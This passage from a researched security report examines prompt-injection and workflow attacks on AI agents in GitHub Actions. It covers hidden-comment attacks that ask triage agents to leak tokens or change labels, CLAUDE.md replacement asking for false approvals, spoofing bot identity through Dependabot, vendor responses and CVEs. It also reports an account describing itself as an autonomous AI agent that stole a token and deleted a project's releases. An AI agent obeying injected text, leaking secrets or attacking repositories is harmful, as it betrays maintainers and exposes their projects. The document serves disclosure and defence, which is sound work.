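The researchers examined 400 of the roughly 5,800 alerts that only the other tools had raised and found 13 real flaws that TaintAWI had missed. If the same rate held for all 5,800, TaintAWI would have missed up to about 190 cases, and probably fewer because several tools may flag the same workflow. The total of 496 may therefore understate the number of workflows with a path for attack, although it overstates the number of serious vulnerabilities.

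### How maintainers responded

The researchers prioritised 187 cases and formally reported 85 of them. The other 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to set one up.

Wang and colleagues had received 26 replies when they published. Maintainers had fixed 21 cases and accepted another three. The other two replies came from OpenAI, about its issue labeller, and from Google, about its example workflow. The researchers list both as only acknowledged, but they also say that Google fixed its example and updated its security guidance, so Google's reply seems to belong with the fixes.

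Two of the fixed flaws, in the projects nnUNet and XTuner, have received CVEs. The researchers say the fixed or accepted cases affect projects with over 130,000 GitHub stars combined. That figure includes 75,373 stars for OpenAI's Codex, which had only acknowledged the report. Without Codex and Google's action, the total is about 57,000.

Nearly every maintainer who replied agreed there was a problem, which gives some outside support to the researchers' judgement. But maintainers who thought a report was mistaken may have ignored it. By publication, the researchers had formally reported only about a quarter of the 343 previously unknown cases, so many maintainers probably did not know about the flaw.

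### The report of 83 hidden commands

On 13 November 2026, the developer blog rulestack reported that the security company Radware had found 83 hidden commands targeting CI in 61 repositories. The post's headline could refer to attacks on AI agents or on ordinary scripts.

Radware's own research, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), counts only 43 attacks on AI agents, in the issues and pull requests of 32 repositories. It excludes another 30 items in which the attacker tried to inject commands into an ordinary workflow script, with no agent involved. The two groups total 73, so the figure of 83 seems to come from a different count. rulestack offers readers a check for "the same workflow mistake", which suggests that many of the 83 were ordinary script injections, so the figure is not a reliable count of attacks on AI agents.

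Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display but an agent may receive. They covered all issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. For comments and earlier months, they relied on an archive that holds only part of GitHub's activity.

The researchers used language models to narrow the results, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and found 43 attacks. The models had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but only 32 were. The other 11 attacks were among items that the models had put in another category. An automated count of such attacks could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

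Most of the hidden text for AI agents that Nakibly and Babo found was harmless. Two-thirds of the 2,281 examples were notes that projects had left for their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from working on the same issue. Anyone who can comment could forge such a note. The most useful notes to forge would be those that record an approval or a skipped check, and the researchers found 47 of these in 10 projects. They saw no attacker copy a project's real notes, but they did not test whether the agents check who wrote a note.

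### What the attackers wanted

The attacker wanted the agent's secrets in 19 of the 43 attacks, tried to get the agent to do an unrelated job in 16, and tried to change its verdict in eight, for example by getting a suspicious issue past a filter.

Many of the attackers chose their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. In nine, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests they had read the project's workflow first.

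Two of the attacks targeted the labelling agent in OpenAI's Codex repository in early April, about a month before Wang and colleagues published their analysis of it. In one, the attacker disguised the request as an update to the agent's instructions and asked it to contact an outside server and print information about the runner. In July, someone hid a request in an ordinary-looking bug report in the Gemini CLI repository, asking the agent that looks for duplicate issues to save a disguised copy of its GITHUB_TOKEN where a later step might publish it.

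In August, three issues in a Microsoft Azure repository contained instructions for a triage agent to change the labels on someone else's pull request. Google's example workflow had allowed much the same misuse. The attempts suggest that wrong labels can be useful to an attacker, particularly in projects that use labels to decide which changes to review or merge.

Other attacks were closer to pranks. One account filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on it to star the account's projects. A user of a small Discord game asked a coding agent to add a command that would secretly give that user a million points.

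Excluding the 11 identical issues, the researchers found 21 attacks in the four months of complete coverage, or about five a month across all new public issues and pull requests. The monthly rate showed no clear upward trend. It was low, although the prominent projects accounted for many of the attacks.

Some of these people were probably bug hunters. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove an attack has worked, and several of the targeted projects have public bounty programmes. Nakibly and Babo excluded clearly labelled harmless tests but kept the rest, because a successful test can expose real secrets. That is reasonable from the maintainer's point of view, but the count of 43 therefore includes people who may have intended no harm.

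The count also leaves out every attack in visible text. It therefore omits the attempt on Cline, in which a stranger put the instruction in an issue's title, and the February attempts on Datadog's triage agent. The true number of attacks is higher, and could be much higher, because most of the published demonstrations also used visible text.

### Whether the hidden attacks would have worked

Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks on five recent models, using a short prompt for the relevant job and imitation tools that recorded what the model tried to do. They did not establish whether any of the attacks succeeded on the real projects.

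Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, carried out eight of them (19%). It complied with four of the eight attempts to change a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Small models are attractive for triage because the agent runs on every new issue, so some projects may well be using a model this vulnerable.

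Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none to 16. The attack failed in those cases, but the agent also did not complete its task.

When the researchers removed the hidden comments, none of the models carried out an attack. Some products, including Claude Code Action, already remove hidden comments, so some of the real attacks may never have reached the model. This doesn't filter visible text. It also deletes the notes that projects leave for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only hidden comments written by outsiders.

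This test is a rough guide to the real risk. The researchers ran each attack once per model, judged only the model's first response, and did not reproduce the projects' own workflows. The test could therefore have missed attacks that need several steps and counted attacks that a project's own protections would have stopped.

On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one targeted project, Microsoft's Wassette, had deleted the attack it received. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read the attacker's instructions months later.

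### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The best evidence of how live agents respond to an attacker comes from an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for StepSecurity, that the account attacked at least seven repositories between 21 February and 2 March 2026.

None of the serious damage came from prompt injection. In the worst case, the attacker stole a personal access token from the security scanner Trivy by exploiting a pull_request_target workflow with a familiar flaw: it ran a stranger's code in a job with secrets. The attacker then made the repository private and deleted years of releases. An AI system may have carried out the attack.

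There were also attempts on AI agents at two organisations, one of them the monitoring company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog staff Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that on 27 February the account filed two issues aimed at a triage workflow that used Claude Code Action. One contained a request to label every open issue, and the other a request to change the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing the code.

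The attacker had evidently read the workflow, because the text referred to defensive instructions in the workflow's prompt. According to the job's output, Claude recognised both issues as manipulation attempts and ignored the instructions in them. Hamsen and colleagues add that even a successful attack would not have exposed sensitive secrets or allowed changes to the code.

About two hours earlier, the same account had attacked another Datadog repository by hiding a command in a file's name. This ordinary script injection worked, and it was more useful to the attacker that day than prompt injection. The attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch, but Datadog's organisation-wide rules protected the main branch.

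The other attempt on an agent used config-file injection, more than three months before Isbarov and colleagues published their study of the technique. On 28 February, the account opened a pull request that replaced the CLAUDE.md file in ambient-code/platform. The project ran its review agent under pull_request_target, let anyone start it, and loaded the pull request's version of the file. The new file contained instructions for Claude to alter the project's README and post a false approval.

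Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers in its review. It also refused a second version that the attacker had disguised as ordinary review guidelines. Sharma notes that the workflow gave the agent only a few commands for reading and commenting, so it could have posted the false approval but could not have changed the README. His conclusion that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the campaign understates these restrictions.

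In the GitInject tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed both configuration-file attacks. The newer model may resist such attacks better, but the requests also differed. An instruction to vandalise a project is easier to recognise as malicious than one telling a reviewer that another team handles a particular kind of flaw.

Four refusals are also too few to show that these agents were safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who makes 100 injection attempts has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. The hackerbot-claw account made two attempts on each agent. An automated attacker could easily make a hundred, though a maintainer would probably notice that many strange issues.

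## How vendors fixed, disclosed and assigned responsibility for the flaws

Datadog had limited what its triage agent could reach, but many other projects rely on their vendor for default settings, for fixes to flaws, and for notice of those flaws and fixes. Vendors' responses ranged from fixing a flaw within days to deciding to change nothing. The same company often handled two reports differently.

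### The responses compared

Most of the times in this table come from the researchers, because vendors seldom publish when they received a report or first answered it.

| Vendor and finding | First reply | Fix | Bounty | CVE or advisory | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: title attack on Security Review | unknown | unknown | $100 | none by April 2026 | blocked one command; documentation |
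| Anthropic: App bypass and open triage setting | unknown | 4 days for the bypass; February to April for the rest | $3,800 plus $1,000 | unknown | code; default settings |
| Anthropic: leak through Hugging Face | unknown | unknown | paid, amount unknown | CVE, June 2026 | code |
| Anthropic: settings file in a pull request | unknown | unknown | unknown | CVE, July 2026 | code |
| Google: triage agent (PromptPwnd) | unknown | within 4 days | unknown | unknown | unknown |
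| Google: issue comments | unknown | unknown | $1,337 | none by April 2026 | wording of the prompt |
| Google: folder trust and command lists | unknown | unknown | unknown | advisory, April 2026; CVE, June | code; default setting |
| Google: cloud credentials on the runner | same day | first changes in 6 days | unknown | unknown | code; setup script |
| GitHub: workflow added by Copilot | unknown | 2 days for the trigger; July 2025 for the editing trick | paid, amount unknown | unknown | code |
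| GitHub: credentials leaked by Copilot | unknown | none confirmed | $500 | none by April 2026 | none confirmed |
| GitHub: private file leaked (GitLost) | unknown | probably July 2026 | unknown | none found | documentation |
| OpenAI: AGENTS.md planted by a dependency | unknown | declined after 49 days | unknown | unknown | none |
| OpenAI: two Codex runs in one folder | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | code; separate jobs |
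| Cline: issue triage | 37 days, a ticket number only | 39 days | unknown | advisory on the altered release | removed the workflows |

The quickest repairs closed one specific route, while the problems with Anthropic's open triage setting took about three months.

Anthropic's bounties did not match its severity ratings. It rated Guan's attack 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100, but rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 and paid $4,800 in total. RyotaK's attack could have reached Anthropic's own repositories, which may explain the difference. Even so, RyotaK thinks researchers have too little incentive to look for such flaws, given the damage the flaws could do.

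Meged, who collected several bounties from Anthropic, objects instead that paying for one bypass at a time lets a vendor treat each as closed while the weakness behind them remains. He told Help Net Security that he could see from each patch where Anthropic had redrawn the boundary, and so where to look next. He does not call the fixes lazy, and he thinks Anthropic was right to pay. He wants the software to recheck, when it uses a piece of data, whether an earlier judgement that the data was safe still holds. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless until a later step publishes its output.

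Google presented its April advisory as an update to Gemini CLI's trust model, which Meged prefers because that description covers the whole design. The broader description did not guarantee a complete fix, however.

### A repair that missed Google's own workflows

Google's advisory covered the fault in which Gemini CLI ignored its list of permitted commands when it approved tool calls automatically. Seven weeks later, Dan Lisichkin, who had reported that fault, found that the list still had no effect in Google's own triage workflows. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *A WIF Of Fresh Access* that the repaired program read the list from a renamed setting, while the workflows still used the old name. Gemini CLI therefore loaded no list and allowed every command.

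He had taken the advisory at face value until one of his tests ran a program that the list should have blocked.

The runner also held a Google Cloud credentials file, the kind Wiz had warned about. Anyone who copied it in time could sign in as the workflow's cloud account. That account could impersonate every other account in the project, including one that could edit nearly everything there. An issue filed by an outsider could therefore have led to control of the project.

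Google told Lisichkin that this project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage automation, which greatly limits the harm Google could have suffered. Its customers may have been worse off, because the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google offered to anyone connecting Gemini CLI Action to Google Cloud, and a customer may have run it in a project that holds real data.

Lisichkin demonstrated the chain in a copy of the workflow, where he relaxed the system prompt so that Gemini would reliably attempt the command. His result is strong evidence that the command list had failed, but because of that change it is weak evidence of how often Gemini would have attempted the command under the original prompt. In an earlier attempt with only the permitted tools, he got about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long before the model lost track.

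Google acknowledged his report on 11 June, the day he sent it, and made the main changes by 17 June. It tightened the restrictions on tools, hid the credential file from the agent and narrowed the permission in the script. The new script protects anyone who runs it from now on, but an organisation that ran the old one would normally keep the broad permission until someone noticed and removed it.

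### Who can start each action by default

By default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action do not start for a user without write access. Wiz found no such check in the other AI actions it lists: Gemini CLI Action, AI Inference, Claude Code Security Review, Qodo's PR-Agent and CodeRabbit's pull-request reviewer. Anthropic maintains both Claude Code Action and Claude Code Security Review, so its own actions differ in this default.

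Wiz regards the missing check as a design choice. That choice is defensible for a general building block such as AI Inference, because its author cannot know what a project will connect to it, but it is harder to defend for an agent that can run shell commands.

Maintainers can weaken the check in two ways. They can admit users who lack write access, as Cline did, or they can admit bots.

Anthropic has made it harder to open Claude Code Action to everyone by accident. According to its security guide, maintainers must now turn on a second setting that acknowledges the risk. The workflow must also supply its own GitHub token, so the agent gets the permissions written in the workflow file instead of the Claude App's broader ones. A maintainer who copies someone else's workflow will probably copy the acknowledgement too, but the second setting gives reviewers another chance to notice the open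 access.

### What Wiz found in the bot settings

Wiz showed that admitting bots was often no safer than admitting strangers. Its post is undated, but Wiz tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the post probably describes the actions as they were around the turn of 2026.

Maintainers could set both Claude Code Action and Codex Action to admit all bots. The actions identified a bot by its name and did not check whether the project had installed it, so an attacker could create a GitHub App and be admitted as a bot. RyotaK exploited the same mistake, but the flaw he found needed no special setting.

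Naming one permitted bot was safer, but if nobody had registered an App under that name, an attacker could register one and be trusted as the permitted bot. Wiz compares this to a stranger buying an expired web address.

The most practical of these attacks used Dependabot, GitHub's own bot for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. Several popular projects let Dependabot start Claude Code Action. An outsider could get Dependabot to respond on the outsider's own pull request, and GitHub then recorded Dependabot as the account that triggered the event. Wiz published logs showing that the action rejected a run started by the outsider but accepted one that Dependabot appeared to have started. The action checked the account recorded for the event, but the text that reached the model still came from the outsider.

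OpenAI responded by letting maintainers list individual bots and by no longer trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic changed its documentation to make clear that permitted bots need no write access. OpenAI's response is better, because it helps maintainers who never reread the documentation. (Anthropic's January fix for RyotaK's bypass did change the default, so bots can no longer start Claude Code Action unless a maintainer admits them.)

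Wiz also warns about detailed logging. When a maintainer turns on full output to find a bug, the log records everything the agent reads, and on a public repository anyone can read that log. In Wiz's test, Claude recognised that a file contained secrets and would not repeat them, but it had to open the file to find that out, which put the contents in the log.

More recent versions of Claude Code Action still have the default check, and researchers are still finding gaps around it. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes one in version 1.0.185. The action can start when someone adds a label to an issue. It checks that a person with write access caused the run, and it ignores comments that arrive after the trigger, a precaution Anthropic had adopted in response to RyotaK. In this version the two checks referred to different events, so someone with only the triage role could get text into a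 run that appeared to have approval. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 (high). A project has to grant the triage role, so a complete stranger could not have used the flaw.

### The dispute over advisories

Because his attacks received no CVEs or advisories, Guan is most concerned about users who have pinned an action, which fixes their workflow to one version and means they do not receive updates automatically. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that a scanner will not flag a flaw that has no CVE, and that a security team has nothing to track without an advisory.

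Pinning is good practice because it protects a project if somebody slips malicious code into the action's next release. The users who never hear about a flaw therefore include some of the most careful ones.

The best argument for the vendors is that a CVE normally lists the affected versions and the version that fixes them. If the fault is that a model may follow a stranger's text, there may be no fixed version to list. Anthropic's update to Claude Code Security Review blocked only one command, so a CVE listing it as the fix would have reassured users who were still exposed. Anthropic had also stated the limit in its guide, and a documented limit is not usually a vulnerability.

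This is a reasonable argument against issuing a CVE but a poor one for saying nothing to existing users, since an advisory can recommend a precaution even when there is no patch. People who installed Anthropic's action before the warning appeared in the guide had little reason to reread the guide.

The point about pinning does not apply to Copilot's coding agent, because GitHub runs it and can change it for everyone at once. A notice could still have helped its users. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan advises them to check whether issues they had already assigned to Copilot contained hidden comments. If any did, the project might need to replace credentials, which an update to the service would not do.

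### What the later CVEs settle

In June and July 2026, CVE records appeared for three faults in the vendors' agents: the Hugging Face leak in Claude Code, the start-up fault in Gemini CLI, and Claude Code Action's loading of a settings file from a stranger's pull request. The vendors can evidently use the CVE system for flaws in AI agents when they choose to.

The last of these is almost exactly what Guan asked for. The OSV record lists each affected release of Claude Code Action, up to 1.0.73, so a scanner can match a pinned version against it. However, the record did not appear until 16 July. Anthropic must have released the fix, in 1.0.74, at least six weeks earlier, because RyotaK's article of 1 June already refers to version 1.0.94. The delay did not affect users with automatic updates, but users who had pinned an affected version, for whom the record matters most, remained exposed to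 a flaw whose fix attackers could already study.

Google did better with its April advisory, which is listed in the GitHub Advisory Database. Google explained that Gemini CLI Action normally runs the newest version of Gemini CLI, and told anyone who had specified an older version to upgrade and review their settings. However, Lisichkin's second finding showed that a maintainer who upgraded as instructed but kept the old setting name still had an agent that could run any command.

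All three CVEs concern software that failed to enforce a rule. None covers an agent misusing tools its maintainers had allowed, as happened in Guan's attacks, so they do not resolve his complaint about those attacks. The CVEs are consistent with the vendors' distinction between a bug and a known limit.

The CVEs issued for two projects in Wang and colleagues' study, nnUNet and XTuner, weaken that distinction. Both projects had workflows that exposed an agent to outside text, and the fault lay in how each project had connected the model to its pipeline. A vendor's action with the same design could presumably receive a CVE too. The difference is that those projects could repair their workflows and name the fixed versions.

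### When a flaw is the customer's configuration

Vendors also say that the customer misconfigured the product. This is often true, and the cases differ mainly in where the customer got the configuration.

GitHub has a good case that it was not to blame for GitLost, since Noma's researchers had to add a token with access to a private repository. Anthropic would have a fairly good case that it was not to blame for the Cline flaw, because Cline gave its agent far more power than Anthropic advised for a workflow open to everyone. In Cline's post-mortem, Rizwan does not try to shift the blame.

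The case for holding customers responsible is much weaker when they copied the vendor's configuration. Anthropic's sample triage workflow included a setting that the company described as risky in its own documentation. GitHub's starter template pasted a model's answer into a shell command. Google's setup script granted an excessive cloud permission. In each case, a maintainer could reasonably assume that the company that built the tool knew how to configure it.

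Correcting a sample workflow does not fix existing copies, and scanners that look for vulnerable versions cannot find those copies because they have no version number. GitHub hosts the public copies and could search for them and notify their owners, much as Wang and colleagues did with far fewer resources.

### GitHub's security roadmap for Actions

In March, GitHub (2026) published a plan to make GitHub Actions safer by default. It was responding to attacks on pipelines in general, such as the theft from Trivy, and the plan does not mention prompt injection. Four of its features would still affect the attacks on AI agents:

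- **Trigger rules** limit who may start workflows across an organisation, and on which events. A trial mode shows what a rule would have blocked before anyone enforces it.
- **Scoped secrets** tie a credential to a particular branch, environment or workflow. At the time of the plan, a secret was available across a repository or an organisation.
- **An outbound firewall** limits the addresses a GitHub-hosted runner can contact and the kinds of request it can make. It operates outside the runner, so an attacker who takes over the machine cannot turn it off.
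- **Locked dependencies** fix the exact version of every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions load.

GitHub aimed to put the trigger rules, scoped secrets and locked dependencies into general release in about six months, by late September. For the firewall, it promised only a public preview in six to nine months, by late December. The trigger rules are now available, and GitHub set 2 December as the date for blocking pull_request_target by default on public repositories. It is unclear whether GitHub met its targets for scoped secrets and the firewall.

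### Which attacks the features would stop

The following assessments are inferences from GitHub's descriptions of the features, not test results. "If outsiders are excluded" means the rule works only for a project willing to stop strangers from starting its agent.

| Attack | Trigger rules | Scoped secrets | Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini triage agent posts its keys | if outsiders are excluded | no | no |
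| Cline's publishing tokens | if outsiders are excluded | no | partly |
| Workflow file added by Copilot | probably | yes | no |
| Copilot leaks its own credentials | no | no | no |
| Stranger's App starts Claude | yes | no | no |
| Private file posted in a comment | no | no | no |
| Key leaked through Hugging Face | if outsiders are excluded | no | if the site is not allowed |
| Google Cloud credentials sent to a server | if outsiders are excluded | no | yes |

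Scoped secrets would have stopped the attack that adnanthekhan reported to GitHub in 2025. In that attack, Copilot added a new workflow file, which would not have matched the conditions attached to the secret. But scoping would not have helped in most of the other cases, because the agent leaked a credential that its own workflow was supposed to have.

Cline's failure is the most instructive because its publishing tokens already went only to the release workflows, as scoping would have required, but the shared cache offered a way around that restriction. Separate caches would have helped, but GitHub's plan does not include them.

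The firewall is more useful against attackers who need their own server. It would have stopped Lisichkin's demonstration, in which the runner sent the credential file to his server, and could have made tokens harder to extract from Cline's nightly job. It might also have blocked the Hugging Face leak, because each project would draw up its own list of allowed addresses and most don't need that site to sort issues. Limiting the kinds of request would not help a project that did need the site, since the agent leaked the key by downloading files. Any usable list must also include GitHub, where most of the demonstrated leaks appeared.

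Trigger rules would stop the largest number of attacks, but they depend on GitHub correctly identifying who triggered an event. GitHub gives Dependabot as an example of automation that a rule might trust. An outsider who can get an event attributed to Dependabot, as Wiz did, might pass such a rule.

Locked dependencies would not stop any of the attacks in the table. Later in RyotaK's scenario, they would have kept malicious code in Anthropic's action from reaching other projects until each chose to update. They would also pin far more workflows than are pinned today, so more projects would depend on a CVE or an advisory to learn that their locked version is unsafe.
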